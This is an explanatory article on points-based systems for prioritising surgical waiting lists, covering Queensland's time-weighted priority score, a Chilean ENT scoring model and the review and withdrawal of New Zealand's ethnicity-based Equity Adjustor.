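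A points system isn't fitted to spending records, so it can't absorb past undertreatment from them. But the people who fill it in can still distort the scores. In a 2004 survey of surgeons, only a fifth thought the criteria ranked patients effectively, and nearly three-quarters preferred their own judgement. An analysis of more than 5,000 scores from 16 general surgeons found that some were gaming the system, and two other studies found surgeons who first decided whether to operate, then chose a score to match. A study of heart bypass patients, however, found no inflated scores.

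Districts also set different pass marks. A patient in Counties Manukau needed a score more than 20% higher than a patient in neighbouring Auckland to qualify for cataract surgery. Health New Zealand adds that many of the forms have never been formally evaluated.

### A score that grows with time

In the Australian state of Queensland, Powers, McGree and colleagues (2023), in *Managing surgical waiting lists through dynamic priority scoring*, designed a score that combines need with time waited. Australian surgeons put each patient in one of three urgency categories, with recommended maximum waits of 30, 90 and 365 days. The priority score is

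$$P = \frac{t}{M}\,(1 + c),$$

where $t$ is the number of days waited, $M$ is the maximum wait for the patient's category and $c$ is a clinical score from 0 to 1. To set the weights behind $c$, clinicians chose repeatedly between two hypothetical patients, and software worked out what weights their choices implied. This took about 17 choices for each type of operation.

The team wrote forms for ten types of general surgery. Suppose that a hospital added one for hips and that Maureen, in the 365-day category, had a clinical score of 0.6. After 200 days her priority would be

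$$P = \frac{200}{365} \times 1.6 = 0.88.$$

Daniel, with a clinical score of 0.2, would need to wait 267 days to reach the same figure. Maureen moves up faster because her hip is worse, but Daniel's score keeps rising while he waits, so a stream of sicker patients can't delay him indefinitely. The same rule would keep a stream of quick cases from indefinitely delaying complex ones.

The clinicians' forms leave out the weights so that surgeons can't easily tick boxes to reach the score they want, but this also makes the system less transparent to the people who use it. Hiding the weights protects only the clinical score, which affects priority less than the category does. The highest possible clinical score doubles a patient's priority, whereas moving Maureen from the 365-day category to the 90-day one multiplies hers by four. Powers and colleagues note that surgeons already recategorise patients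 in this way to get them treated sooner.

Researchers tested the score in a simulation using the records of about 850 patients. Compared with the existing system, patients in the least urgent category waited 26.5 days less on average, and those in the most urgent category waited 2.3 days more. The share of the most urgent patients treated within 30 days fell from 76% to 61%, while the share of the least urgent treated within a year rose from 52% to 74%. Across all patients, the share treated on time fell from 69% to 62%. The researchers consider this a fairer distribution of waiting times and expect no significant harm to urgent patients, but the simulation did not measure patients' health.

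### Twenty factors and seven doctors

A points system can count chronic illness in the patient's favour. Silva-Aravena, Morales and D'Afonseca (2026), in *A hybrid AHP and K-means model for biopsychosocial surgical prioritization*, built one for an ear, nose and throat unit in Chile with 205 patients. Seven doctors rated the importance of 20 factors from 0 to 10, and each factor's weight is its share of all the points they gave. Severity has the largest weight, at 0.081. Expected improvement from surgery has a weight of 0.055, and having other illnesses has a weight of 0.047.

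Age is not one of the 20 factors, but it could affect a patient's score indirectly. The two factors for capacity to study and to work have a combined weight of 0.092, which is more than the weight for severity. Depending on how doctors score retired patients, an older patient might be unable to earn those points, however ill they were. Anyone can find this fault by reading the list of weights.

In simulations, high-priority patients waited less than they would have under first come, first served, but almost any ranking would shorten waits for the people it ranks first. All seven doctors worked at the same hospital, so doctors elsewhere might have produced different weights.

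### New Zealand's Equity Adjustor

The Equity Adjustor used points to try to correct unequal waiting. An analyst and a surgeon in Auckland's urology service developed it after two cruder schemes during the pandemic. One had moved Māori and Pacific patients from the lowest priority category to the next one up, and the other had credited them with 30 extra days of waiting. From 31 October 2022, Auckland applied the tool to all its lists for planned procedures.

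The tool ordered patients after a specialist had accepted them for surgery and given them a priority category. It used six factors:

- clinical specialty
- priority category
- days already waited
- ethnicity (Māori, Pacific or neither)
- deprivation of the area where the patient lived
- whether they lived outside Auckland

Patients got a starting score and gained points each day, faster after a set wait. Staff booked people whose scores passed a threshold, and clinicians could overrule the order. Time waited had the largest effect over a year and ethnicity the second largest, while deprivation and location made little difference.

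The Southern district built a similar tool, which went live in May 2023. Its developers meant urgency and time waited to make up 40% of the score, but a routine patient earned only 1.3 points in a year of waiting. Patients from the most deprived tenth of areas got three points on the first day, as many as a routine patient earned by waiting 840 days. Māori and Pacific patients got one point, equal to 280 days of waiting.

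Neither tool gave points for old age or chronic illness as such. The Southern tool came closest by giving up to two points for recent emergency visits, which chronically ill people make more often.

### The dispute over ethnicity

Supporters of counting ethnicity argued that Māori and Pacific patients fare worse at every stage of planned care, and that poverty doesn't fully explain it. Between 2009 and 2013, for instance, Māori patients were 60% more likely than Europeans to die within 30 days of an operation under general anaesthetic. Supporters also cited the health service's duties under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. New Zealand law allows measures that help a group disadvantaged by discrimination if the measures are rational and proportionate.

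The main difficulty is that a person's ethnicity doesn't show how ill they are. Two people with the same condition, category and address would have had different places in the queue because of their ethnicity. The designers meant to prevent patients from overtaking others in a more urgent category who had waited equally long, but the urology settings allowed it. A Māori patient in the third category could pass a non-Māori, non-Pacific patient in the first after both had waited 145 to 160 days, although by then the hospital would have booked most first-category patients.

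The size of the adjustment was also hard to defend. The Southern team considered giving ethnicity 40% of the score but settled on 10%, partly because ethnicity overlapped with deprivation. At that weight, the number of Māori and Pacific people among the first 700 patients rose two- to threefold. The developers judged this increase about right by eye.

McBeth (2024) reported in *Equity adjustor for surgical wait lists stopped* that the tool had become "highly politicised". A points bonus for patients over 80 could meet the same resistance, because anyone who loses a place can see exactly why they lost it.

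### The evaluation and the end of the tool

Health New Zealand's chief executive commissioned an independent review in June 2023. The panel, chaired by the epidemiologist Rod Jackson, concluded that adjusting for demonstrated inequities was legally and ethically justifiable. But it couldn't tell whether either tool had reduced those inequities, because hospitals had started several other measures at the same time, some waits had begun to improve before the tools were introduced, and nobody had planned how to measure the results. The panel found no evidence of harm, but hospitals hadn't collected data on harm, so this finding is only weak reassurance.

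The panel also criticised the developers for setting the points by opinion and trial and error instead of estimating from local records how much longer each group waited. In Auckland the developers repeatedly changed the settings without documenting the changes. Staff the panel interviewed could not fully describe how the tool worked, so publishing its formula would not be enough to make the ranking transparent.

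The panel suggested a statistical analysis of the time from referral to surgery, with age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation and location as possible factors. This would give the weights a stronger basis in evidence, but Health New Zealand acknowledges that it would not account for surgical need. That could be a serious flaw for age. In England, over-65s are slightly less likely than working-age adults to have waited more than a year, so a tool that equalised waits would move older people down the list, even if they were sicker and should have waited less.

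The panel recommended that hospitals keep using the tools until the country had a national plan, on conditions that included better methods. Health New Zealand rejected that recommendation but accepted the others. In August 2024 it announced that Auckland would stop using the Equity Adjustor, as the Northern and Southern regions already had. Its chief clinical officer, Richard Sullivan, said the findings called for "a fundamental relook" rather than gradual improvements to tools that were not robust.

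Auckland went back to its earlier system for managing the lists, which relies on CPAC scores. The panel had not evaluated those scores to the same standard because they were outside its remit, but it found that the existing system was "not neutral" and left some groups waiting longer. Health New Zealand therefore dropped one set of points for lack of evidence and returned to another that also has little evidence to support it. McBeth reported that Health New Zealand had not decided whether to adopt a replacement.
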